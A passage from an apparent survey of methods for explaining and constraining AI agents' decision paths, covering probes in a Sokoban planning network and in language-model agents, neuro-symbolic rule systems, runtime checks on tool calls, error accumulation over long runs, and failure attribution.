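The most detailed account of an agent's internal decision path comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, which run three times before every move. Training rewarded it for solving puzzles but gave it no planning procedure and no model of the game's rules. It still plays as if it looks ahead. Showing such a network the opening position ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

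*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test whether the network represents moves it hasn't made yet. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal values. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. For each square, one probe predicted which way a box would next be pushed off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

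The probe gives each answer k a score by multiplying the square's numbers g by a learned list of weights and adding up the results:

score(k) = w_k · g

Each probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. The predictions concern everything the agent will do until the game ends, so Bush and colleagues could check them only after a game had finished. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

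The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. This matters because a powerful enough classifier might work out the solution itself, and we would then learn nothing about the network from its success. Giving a probe the numbers from the surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network stores each prediction at the square it concerns.

The predictions form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some games, a route towards a target turns out to be blocked, and a longer one replaces it. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

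### Redirecting the plan

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. A refund network could represent the length of Dana's message accurately and still base its decision on the delivery date. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the stored moves and watched where the agent went.

They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. At each square on the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's numbers:

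new g = g + w_never

They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size. They tested 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
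|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sent the agent the long way surprisingly often, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to change its route. Edits using the probe weights worked much better, which is good evidence that the stored moves influence the moves the agent makes. But the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step, so the results don't show that the agent would stick to a new plan after a single edit.

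In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network of the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others, the long-term channels, cover later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the second move in a long-term channel until the first is over.

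When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. They also edited the network in 10,000 game situations to make the agent take a different move of their choice:

| What they edited | Agent made the chosen move |
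|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the next move | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Values picked out by a box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Values picked out by an agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The highest score is the least informative because it comes from channels that hold the move the network is about to output, so editing them is almost the same as overwriting the output. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

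Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour but doesn't cause it, because a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. That conclusion seems too strong, given how well Bush's probes redirected the agent. But a probe can evidently combine values that the network uses with values that it doesn't, and its accuracy doesn't show how much of each it contains.

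### How the network extends and abandons a plan

Because the path channels are easy to read, Taufeeque and colleagues could work out what the weights between them do. A planned route develops like this:

1. The network marks a first move next to each box, and a last move next to each target.
2. Its weights copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Weaker weights copy it into channels for other directions, so routes continue straight where they can.
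3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route. The same weights that extended the route carry the negative values back along it and weaken it.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one level, a route growing backwards from a target goes straight on at a fork, turns at a wall and runs into a second wall. Negative values then spread back along the route and weaken the choice to go straight at the fork. The other branch replaces it and meets the route growing from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the plan went straight through that wall. Across 512 levels, similar edits preserved the threatened part of the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term plans can also weaken for other reasons, such as competition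 between directions.

The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, but it seems to do so because it favours whichever route connects first, and a short route normally does. An observer could wrongly conclude that it compares the routes' lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two half-built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, it chose the shorter.

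The account also helped the researchers fix a failure on large boards. The network had learned on small boards, and on larger ones its plans faded before they could connect. It could solve a zigzag level only up to 15 squares wide. After the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, it solved versions up to 25 squares wide.

Four more networks, trained separately, developed similar channels and weights. Parts of the original network remain unexplained, including 21 channels with no clear meaning and how the agent decides when to switch boxes. Moving an obstacle slightly can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

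### What a distilled tree would have missed

A tree distilled from this agent would predict the agent's next move from features of the board. Its path for one push might be "box to the right of the agent → free square beyond it → push right". Even if the tree always chose the same move as the network, the path would leave out the target the network had planned for that box, the moves it had planned next, and the blocked route it had already abandoned.

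Like any tree without access to a policy's memory, it also couldn't tell whether the network had just begun a plan or almost finished it, because the board stays the same while the agent pauses.

Adding the planned moves to the tree's features could make the tree very small, with paths such as "planned push from this square: right → push right". Such a path would correctly identify an immediate cause of the action, but it wouldn't explain how the network arrived at the plan, or that the network selected the route because it was the first to connect.

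The order of steps in a trace can also be misleading. If a refund agent decides to pay before it looks up Dana's order, the log will still show the lookup before the payment. Detecting this would require finding that decision in the network before the lookup and showing that changing it there changes the outcome.

### Probes for tool choice

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) take the first of those steps for language-model agents. They read the internal values of two models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, just before each action. From these values, one probe predicts whether the step requires a tool, and another predicts whether the next tool call carries low, medium or high risk.

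The probes don't read the raw values directly. A sparse autoencoder first rewrites them as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Ideally, each remaining entry, called a feature, responds to one recognisable kind of text, so a person can see what contributed to a prediction. The probe then combines the features into a probability:

P(tool required) = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the list of features, w and b are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. In one conversation about shares, the probability was 0.88 when the user asked for Tesla's income statement and 0.20 at the follow-up step.

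Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on recorded agent runs from a collection called Nemotron. They then tested them on runs the probes hadn't seen, and compared them with probes that read the raw values:

| Prediction | Model | Sparse features | Raw values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool required? | GPT-OSS 20B | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| Is a tool required? | Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| How risky is the call? | GPT-OSS 20B | 90.3% | 94.0% |
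| How risky is the call? | Gemma 3 27B | 88.5% | 96.3% |

The raw values gave more accurate predictions every time. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the sparse features because a person can inspect them when something goes wrong.

About half the steps required a tool, so the scores for predicting whether a tool was needed are well above chance. The risk scores are less impressive than they look, because always answering "low" would be right 89% of the time for GPT-OSS and 87% for Gemma. But that strategy would miss every high-risk call, while the sparse probes found 49 of GPT-OSS's 69 and 61 of Gemma's 89.

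The features that best predicted tool use had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". Gemma's strongest features for predicting risk concerned passwords and logins. These labels describe the subject of the text more than any rule for choosing a tool. Requests about numbers often need a calculator or fresh data, so a classifier given only the words might predict tool use nearly as well. Tatsat and Shater don't report a comparison with such a classifier, though that kind of comparison made the Sokoban probes convincing.

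### A signal the model doesn't act on

The first probe was trained on the correct next action in each recorded run, so it predicts whether a tool is needed, which may differ from what the model will do. On unseen Nemotron tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those failures. A shop could use the probe to catch a refund agent that is about to issue a refund without looking up the order.

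Those same cases, though, make it harder to explain the agent's choices by what the probe detects. The network contained enough information for a probe to detect that a tool was needed, yet the model didn't call one, so whatever the probe detected wasn't enough to produce the call.

The gap is wider on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a separate set of tasks on which Tatsat and Shater tested the probes without retraining them. The sparse probe was correct at 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. But Gemma itself called a tool at 98.5% of the steps that needed none, and GPT-OSS did so at 56.3%. The risk probe transferred badly, matching the assigned risk level less than half the time for both models. In one trading task, it rated every step high-risk, even those that only fetched account or order details.

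Tatsat and Shater also removed features to see which ones mattered. Setting the ten strongest GPT-OSS features to zero reversed the probe's answer at four of ten steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed the answer at only one of ten steps. They removed the features after extracting them from the language model and reran only the probe, so the model's choice of tool couldn't change. The experiment shows what the probe relies on, and they leave tests of the model itself to future work.

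The Sokoban experiments suggest how such a test could work. Someone could weaken the refund agent's "tool required" signal just before it normally looks up Dana's order, then let the model continue. If the agent then paid the refund without a lookup far more often than after a random change of the same size, the signal would be a cause of the call. If its behaviour didn't change, the probe could still be useful as an alarm, but a path that gave "the model recognised that it needed the order details" as the reason for the lookup would be unsupported.

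### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to trace the causes of one output through a language model. Like the tool probes, it uses sparse features, but it also includes estimates of how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next word. Removing the weak connections leaves a network of arrows from the prompt to the output. The best-known examples come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words were active before it began the second line.

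The method avoids the difficulty with attention by holding the attention weights at the values they had for that prompt. The contributions then add up, as they do for a ReLU network with a fixed activation pattern. As a result, the graph can't show why the model attended to one part of the prompt more than another.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They tested some connections by changing features inside the model and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted. Reading a signal with a probe does not include this test. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that these explanations hold only for the prompt in question, whereas an account of a network's weights applies to every input.

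For Dana's refund, an attribution graph might show that a feature for "12 days" contributed to the word "refund", and intervening on that feature could confirm that contribution. The graph would not show why the model attended to the delivery date instead of the length of her message, and the shop would need a new graph for the next customer.

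## Can an agent be built so that its decision path is part of the computation?

The methods so far start with a finished agent and try to recover a path from it. The shop could instead write the path first, as ordinary code that makes the main choices and calls a neural network only for questions that code can't answer. Suppose customers type their order number into a form and describe the problem in a message:

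1. Call "verify". If the identity isn't confirmed, deny.
2. Call "lookup". If the order arrived no more than 30 days ago, refund.
3. Otherwise, ask a language model whether the message reports a safety fault. If it does, refund. If not, deny.

For Dana's 12-day-old kettle, the path is "identity confirmed → 12 days → refund". Nobody has to test whether the date mattered, because step 2 produced the refund. The length of her message can't have mattered, because the code doesn't use the message until step 3. If the kettle had arrived 45 days ago, the path might be "identity confirmed → 45 days → safety fault: yes → refund", and its last condition would be a network's output.

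### Rules that choose among neural skills

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes NEXUS, a system that splits the agent into two levels because code that picks every joystick movement in a video game is hard to write. At every time step, a top-level policy picks a skill, such as "fight enemies", and a neural network for that skill picks the movement. Each skill has its own reward, and all the skills learn from the same play, including steps where another skill was in control.

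The top level comes in three versions:

- **Neural:** a network estimates the future game score for each skill and picks the highest.
- **Symbolic:** a short program of if-else rules picks the skill.
- **Neuro-symbolic:** rules determine which skills are allowed, and a network picks among those.

For Seaquest, the submarine game from earlier, the symbolic program is:

- If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
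- Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
- Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
- Otherwise, fight.

NEXUS's rules contain four conditions, and a decision takes three checks on average. NUDGE, an older method whose rules pick the movements directly, uses 46 conditions and about 24 checks per decision. The comparison makes NEXUS look simpler than it is because it leaves out the neural skills that pick its movements.

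GPT-4o drafted the skills, rewards and rules from the game's manual. The researchers then removed a skill, set the distances and reordered the priorities. A path through these rules is the true reason the agent chose a skill, but it doesn't show what a network learned, because the rules came from GPT-4o and the researchers.

The table compares the three versions with PQN, an ordinary network trained without skills. The figures are averages over six training runs.

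| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo score | Share of Kangaroo level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |

In Seaquest, the readable rules didn't reduce performance. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs towards her child, the symbolic version scored 45% less than the neural one but climbed further. The neural version's scores varied so much between training runs that the difference in score could be chance. Kangaroo also gives points for punching monkeys, so a higher score doesn't always mean better progress. In Pong, Breakout and Freeway, NEXUS did about as well as ordinary networks, and in Crafter it learned all five of its target skills.

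Making the movements readable too doesn't always hurt performance. NUDGE scored only 47 in Seaquest, but in Kangaroo it scored 1,522 and completed the level. Emunds and colleagues point out that NUDGE needs far more hand-written logic.

The rules helped most when the game changed after training. The researchers removed all the enemies from Seaquest without retraining the agents. PQN and the neural version of NEXUS then scored 0, while the neuro-symbolic version scored 2,483 and the symbolic version 9,417. But in Kangaroo, removing the threats cut the symbolic version's score from 1,030 to 449.

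The neuro-symbolic version is harder to read than its rules suggest. In Seaquest, the rules always allow fighting, so the network makes the final choice whenever they also allow another skill. The rescue skill controlled the agent in about 20% of all steps and 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it, so the rules must have allowed it in about two-thirds of all steps. The network had to choose in each of those. Performance fell markedly when the researchers replaced the network's choices with random ones, so these choices matter. A typical path would be "fighting and rescuing allowed → fight", with no reason given for choosing to fight.

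The researchers also gave the agents the objects' positions directly, so the networks didn't have to find them on the screen. When they added detection errors during testing, all the versions did much worse in Seaquest. In a real system, "an enemy is close" would depend on a detector, so a decision path could follow the rules correctly but start from a false observation.

### From a recorded run to a program

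In NEXUS, people and a language model write the rules before training. For repetitive office work, a recorded run can provide a first draft instead. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the Atlas display, turns a computer-operating agent's run into a reusable program that mixes ordinary branches, loops and scripts with calls to neural networks. One kind of call finds a described item on the screen, such as "File menu", for the program to click. Another answers a yes-or-no question about the screen.

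One of their examples starts with a request to make the background blue on every slide of a presentation:

1. **The recorded run.** The agent clicked the first slide, pressed Ctrl+A to select them all and chose blue from a menu, but only the first slide changed. After several more attempts, it ran code that changed every slide. The run took 12 steps.
2. **The first program.** A language model converted the run into a program and replaced screen coordinates with descriptions such as "slide 1 thumbnail". It kept only the first four steps, which were the ones that had failed.
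3. **The diagnosis.** The program turned only the first slide blue. A judging system reported that Ctrl+A had no observable effect.
4. **The repair.** The original agent continued from the point of failure, and a coding model used the diagnosis and this continuation to rewrite the program. The final version changes all the slides with a script, opens the File menu and clicks "Reload" if that option is there. It then checks whether the slide is solid blue and takes further steps if it isn't.

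After two rounds, the program succeeded in all three test runs. The table below compares such programs with the original agents on two collections of computer tasks. ScienceBoard uses scientific software, and OSWorld uses everyday applications.

| Tasks and model | Agent: average success | Agent: succeeds three times out of three | Program: average success | Program: succeeds three times out of three | Agent: cost per run | Program: cost per run |
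|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 26.0% | $0.08 | $0.005 |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 29.6% | 48.7% | 42.6% | $0.52 | $0.008 |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 34.6% | 53.6% | 50.4% | about $0.48 | $0.007 |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 68.4% | 72.9% | 72.0% | about $2.09 | $0.010 |

On OSWorld, the programs were slightly less likely than the agents to succeed on a single attempt, but more likely to succeed on every attempt. The repairs were essential. With Claude Opus 5, programs converted from runs but never repaired succeeded on all three attempts for only 45.2% of tasks. Their results were almost as consistent as those of the repaired programs, but they often failed every time.

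Building a program also costs money. For ScienceBoard, the average was $2.03 with GPT-5.6 Terra, which took about 27 runs to recover, and $5.68 with Claude Opus 5, which took about 11. On OSWorld, the cheapest case took about three runs.

The finished program executes its own decision path, but that path doesn't explain the behavior of the agent whose run it came from. In the slide example, the program omits the agent's failed attempts, so it can't show why the agent made them. Some branches also depend on a network's output. In one image-editing task, a check of the screen returned nothing, and the program skipped the step that exports the image. The log records which branch the program took, but not why the check returned nothing.

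### A network that can be translated into rules

Another approach is to train a network whose structure already resembles a set of rules. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) uses rules that are each an "or" of several "ands", such as "(identity confirmed and order recent) or (identity confirmed and safety fault)". Units in the first layer learn the "ands", and units in the second learn the "ors".

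Each input x is 1 for true or −1 for false. A unit calculates:

output = tanh(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + β)

β = δ × (largest |wᵢ| − sum of all |wᵢ|)

The function tanh maps the result to a value between −1 and 1, and a positive output counts as true. The unit behaves like "and" when δ is 1 and like "or" when δ is −1. Suppose a unit has two inputs, "identity confirmed" and "order recent", each with weight 6. For "and", β = 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, which counts as true. If one is false, the sum is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, which counts as false.

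After training, Baugh and colleagues remove connections that have little or no effect on the agent's choices. They then round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6 and turn each unit into a rule. They prove that a rounded unit and its rule always give the same output, so performance is lost before the units are turned into rules. When the agent needs to choose at random, they round only the first layer and attach probabilities to the rules.

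The table shows average rewards before and after this process. Negative rewards are better when they are closer to zero. In the corridor tasks, the agent's controls are reversed in certain positions, and in the harder versions it can't see which position it is in.

| Task | Trained network | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, position visible | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Short corridor, position hidden | −9.34 | −9.61 |
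| Five-position corridor, position hidden | −14.21 | −15.36 |
| Eleven-position corridor, position hidden | −17.43 | −17.36 |
| Blackjack | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| Corridor with doors | −8.00 | −8.00 |

Most of the performance survives translation into rules, but two of these averages overstate how well the method works. In Taxi, where the agent collects and delivers a passenger, two of the ten sets of rules sometimes failed to finish within 200 steps. The average for the corridor with doors includes only successful translations. Of 32 training runs, 26 learned the task, and 25 of those produced working rules.

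For the short corridor, the rules amount to "go left in position 1, otherwise go right", and position 1 is indeed where the controls are reversed. For Blackjack, the share of games won fell from 42.2% to 40.8%, and the rules were still unreadable. One program had 201 rules with probabilities, and the published examples have 37 conditions each.

Rounding can make a translation fail because it gives weak inputs the same weight as strong ones. In the door task's failed translation, one unit gave its three inputs weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. After rounding, all three weights were 6, so the weakest input could trigger the action alone, and the rules chose two actions at once.

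When the translation works, people can also edit the rules and convert them back into a network. The researchers changed the door task so the agent had to operate the goal instead of walking into it. The edited network finished the changed task in the fewest possible steps without retraining, while an ordinary network trained on the original task failed.

### What a required check proves

A shop may prefer to let a language model choose what to do and use code only to block forbidden actions. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a system for simulated retail and airline desks. For example, the agent can fetch an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. The system checks each tool call before it runs, and if the call breaks a rule, the model has to generate another.

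With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and compliant completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Part of the gain in completion may come from tasks that the agents previously finished by breaking a rule, which these figures don't count.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, found a similar result across seven kinds of customer-service work. With their checks, the system blocked 98% of forbidden requests, up from 32%, while success on permitted requests fell only from 91% to 90%. Putting the procedure in the model's instructions blocked 94% of forbidden requests, but success on permitted ones fell to 64%.

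If the shop's code requires a confirmed identity before every refund, the path proves that the check ran, but not that the agent paid because the identity was confirmed. Once the check has passed, the network can still pay or refuse, and it might base that choice on the length of Dana's message.

The proof also covers only the condition that someone put into code. For the gift-card rule described earlier, the condition Kamath and colleagues print tests whether the payment method matches the original or has a name containing "gift_card". This test alone doesn't establish that the card was already on the customer's account, which the rule requires.

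Other failures don't break any rule about the order of steps. Xiao and colleagues also used their checks to look for unsafe behaviour in 571 recorded agent runs. They caught 87% of the unsafe runs and describe those they missed as "semantic rather than procedural". At the refund desk, an agent could complete every required check and still misunderstand what the customer wrote.

### Does this only move the opaque part?

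In the three-step refund program, the path for a 45-day-old kettle might end with "safety fault: yes → refund". The shop knows that this answer caused the refund, because the code would have denied the refund if the answer had been no. But the shop doesn't know what in Dana's message led to the answer. Someone could fairly object that the shop has only moved the opaque part from the agent into one of its modules.

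The network in that module is no easier to interpret than before, but it decides much less. An unrestricted agent chooses among all its tools at every step, using everything in the run so far, while the module only answers one question about one message. It isn't used for orders within 30 days. The shop can test the module by having staff label a few hundred messages and counting its mistakes. The shop can also lengthen a message without changing the reported fault and check whether the answer changes.

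Suh and colleagues added a network that decides whether each action should go ahead. Because this question is so narrow, they could measure how often the network got it wrong. They tried two models in this role, and both did poorly for a safety check. On 24 actions that it should have blocked, one model let 17 through. The other let only 6 through, but it wrongly interrupted between 9% and 25% of correct runs, depending on the setting.

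Testing the modules separately can also miss failures that arise between them. In one of the computer programs, a short wait made a click miss its target. The program then fell one step behind, so later clicks landed in the wrong places. Testing each click on the correct screen wouldn't have revealed this.

How much the design helps depends on the questions left to the networks. If the shop's module answered "Should this customer get a refund?", the path would be "identity confirmed → model recommends refund → refund". That is exactly what the program would have executed, but it explains almost nothing about the decision. The path would be much more informative if the module answered "Does this message report a safety fault?", because the code determines what follows from the answer. A shop can often divide its policy into questions like that. In Seaquest, "fight enemies" is harder to break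 down without returning to the long lists of rules that NEXUS was meant to avoid.

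## Do the methods hold up over long runs?

Dana's refund takes three steps, but some agents now run for thousands. A method that is nearly always right about a single step can still be wrong about some step in a long run, and the choice that ruined the run may come long before anyone notices a problem.

### How long runs have become

Ou, Guo and colleagues note in *AgentDiagnose* (2025) that an agent's run can span hundreds or thousands of steps. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, worked with about 1,300 transcripts for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most were very long, often many millions of tokens, and some of the agents ran for days. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. In the tests described in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the evaluators let an attempt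 use up to 2.5 million tokens.

There is little evidence about how well any method explains a run of several thousand steps, because the runs that researchers use to test explanations are much shorter. Who&When, the best-known collection of failed runs, has logs of 5 to 130 steps. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) has two sets of failed runs, which average 29.3 and 119.7 steps.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a surrogate chooses the same action as the network 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that it matches the network at every step of a run is the agreement multiplied by itself once per step:

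chance of a full match = (agreement per step)^(number of steps)

| Agreement per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.82 | 0.13 | about 2 in a billion |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.37 | about 4 in 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The same arithmetic applies when a language model reconstructs a path from a log and has a small chance of mislabelling each step.

Real mistakes are rarely independent, though. A refund tree might handle ordinary requests perfectly and fail only on exchanges. Suppose each run has 100 steps. If one run in ten contains 20 mistakes and the others contain none, per-step agreement is 98% and 90% of the runs match completely. If every run contains two mistakes, per-step agreement is still 98%, but no run matches completely. Researchers who want to know how often whole paths are right therefore have to count the runs that match completely.

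### When the surrogate is in control

So far, the surrogate and the network have faced the same situations. If the surrogate runs the refund desk itself, one mistake can lead to others, as it did for the tree trained only on the network's log.

Imitation-learning theory puts a limit on the damage. Suppose a run has T steps, each step can lose at most one point, and the surrogate learned only from the network's own runs. While it is still on the network's route, it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. If its first mistake comes at step t, it could lose a point there and at every later step, or T − t + 1 points in all. Adding this up over all the steps gives:

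expected loss ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

This bound grows with the square of the run's length. With one mistake per 1,000 steps, the bound is about 5 points for a 100-step run and about 500 points for a 1,000-step run.

DAgger, which trains the surrogate on situations from its own runs, can have a bound that grows only in proportion to T:

expected loss ≤ u × ε × T

Here ε is the surrogate's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most points that one wrong action can lose if the network takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 2, the bound for the 1,000-step run is 2 points instead of 500.

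This guarantee holds only if the network is available to label the new situations, training runs for enough rounds, and the surrogate can reach a low error rate in all of those situations, which a seven-question tree may not be able to do. The value of u also has to stay small as runs get longer. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of a run, u is as large as T and the bound again grows with the square of the run's length, a problem that VIPER's weights address.

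These bounds also apply to lost reward, but an explanation can be wrong even when no reward is lost. A surrogate with a 2% error rate in the situations it reaches makes about 20 choices in a 1,000-step run that the network wouldn't have made, even if none of them reduces the reward.

### When an agent can recover

The figure of 13% for 100 steps is too pessimistic if the question is whether the surrogate ends up in the right place. If a refund agent mistypes an order number, the lookup fails and the agent can try again. Suppose a surrogate goes off track with probability 2% at each step, and gets back on track with probability 50% at each step after that. In the long run, it is on track for this share of the time:

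0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02) = 96%

The length of the run no longer matters. The path still contains the detours, so recovery doesn't raise the chance of an exact match.

Some mistakes are permanent, such as paying the wrong customer. If 2% of steps contain a mistake and one mistake in 50 is permanent, the chance of a permanent mistake is 0.04% per step. About 96% of 100-step runs would then avoid a permanent mistake, but only 67% of 1,000-step runs would.

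*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes two experiments that suggest language-model agents recover imperfectly from their own mistakes. In ChainSWE, coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct version before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to continue from their own earlier work. In the other experiment, models read mathematical and logical reasoning that contained a false claim. Their correction rate was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claim was presented as coming from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same claim appeared to be their own thought. That experiment used single claims rather than agent runs, but an agent that trusts its own thoughts in this way would carry a mistake forward for a long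 time.

Recovery is also hard to measure from logs. Ou and colleagues had a language model score 30 web-browsing runs for several skills. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 for breaking a task into parts but only 0.39 for backtracking and exploring alternatives. Such scores are therefore weak evidence of whether errors accumulate or get corrected.

### Do failed runs lose track of the situation?

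Chaduvula and colleagues looked for signs of accumulating error in runs from two benchmarks, one with 50 airline-service tasks and the other with 33 web tasks. GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded, and flagged up to six kinds of problem. One was inconsistent state tracking, in which the agent relied on information that no longer matched the facts, such as an outdated constraint.

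GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of the failed airline runs and 19.4% of the successful ones. Flagged runs succeeded 37.5% of the time, and unflagged runs 73.5%. Chaduvula and colleagues interpret this as "state drift" that builds up until the agent can no longer recover.

The percentages don't fit the reported number of runs. The paper lists 28 successes and 22 failures, but no whole number out of 22 gives 52.6%, and none out of 28 gives 19.4%. The percentages match 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, and the two success rates also fit these counts. If three failed runs were counted as successes by mistake, the corrected shares would be between 45% and 59% for failures and between 11% and 21% for successes, so the share would still be higher among failures.

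The sample is small, however. If the flag had nothing to do with failure, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the researchers examined six flags. Each flag also covers a whole run and doesn't record when the problem began, so the results can't show that the problem built up gradually. A difficult task might cause both the confusion and the failure.

GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool use in 45.2% of successful airline runs but only 31.6% of failed ones, which also fits the idea that agents often recover. Many runs evidently contain tool errors that do no lasting harm, so counting errors is a poor way to predict the outcome.

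Only two of the 33 web runs succeeded, so the results provide very little evidence about what distinguishes success from failure. GPT-5 flagged a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and the paper calls such choices "hard blockers". But if the 15 flags had been distributed at random among the runs, there would have been a 29% chance that neither success would be flagged.

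Chaduvula and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs. They trained a simple statistical model to predict success in the airline tasks from the six flags, then applied SHAP to that model. Alignment with the user's intent had the highest score (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and correct tool use (0.415). As the researchers acknowledge, these scores explain the statistical model's predictions, not the agent's choices. They conclude that such methods can't reliably locate the fault in a particular run. But SHAP couldn't have located a fault in this experiment, because it received only six yes-or-no flags and no information about individual steps.

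### Finding the step that ruined the run

When a run fails, knowing where it went wrong may be more useful than having the full decision path. Researchers call finding that point failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Suppose Dana has two orders and wants a refund for the recent one. At step 4, the agent copies the wrong order number into its notes. It looks up that order at step 5, refuses the refund at step 9 because the order is 45 days old, and receives Dana's complaint at step 12. The refusal follows correctly from what the agent had found, though it looks like the mistake. The decisive step is step 4, because with the right number the agent would have found the recent order and issued the refund.

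Two collections from 2025 gave researchers a common starting point. TRAIL contains traces in which people marked and classified the errors. Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, and experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automatic method in the paper that introduced Who&When scored 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. The agent score is more lenient. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

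Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, report the best current results on the full collection. Their method works in four stages:

1. A language model finds which steps used the instructions, results or conclusions of earlier ones, and records these links in a graph.
2. It lists the steps that may have broken a requirement of the task.
3. It traces where each suspected error came from and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it.
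4. It compares the suspects and picks the decisive step.

In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The correct number was six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the second agent left it out of the comparison. The method traced the wrong answer to step 16, which matched the experts' label.

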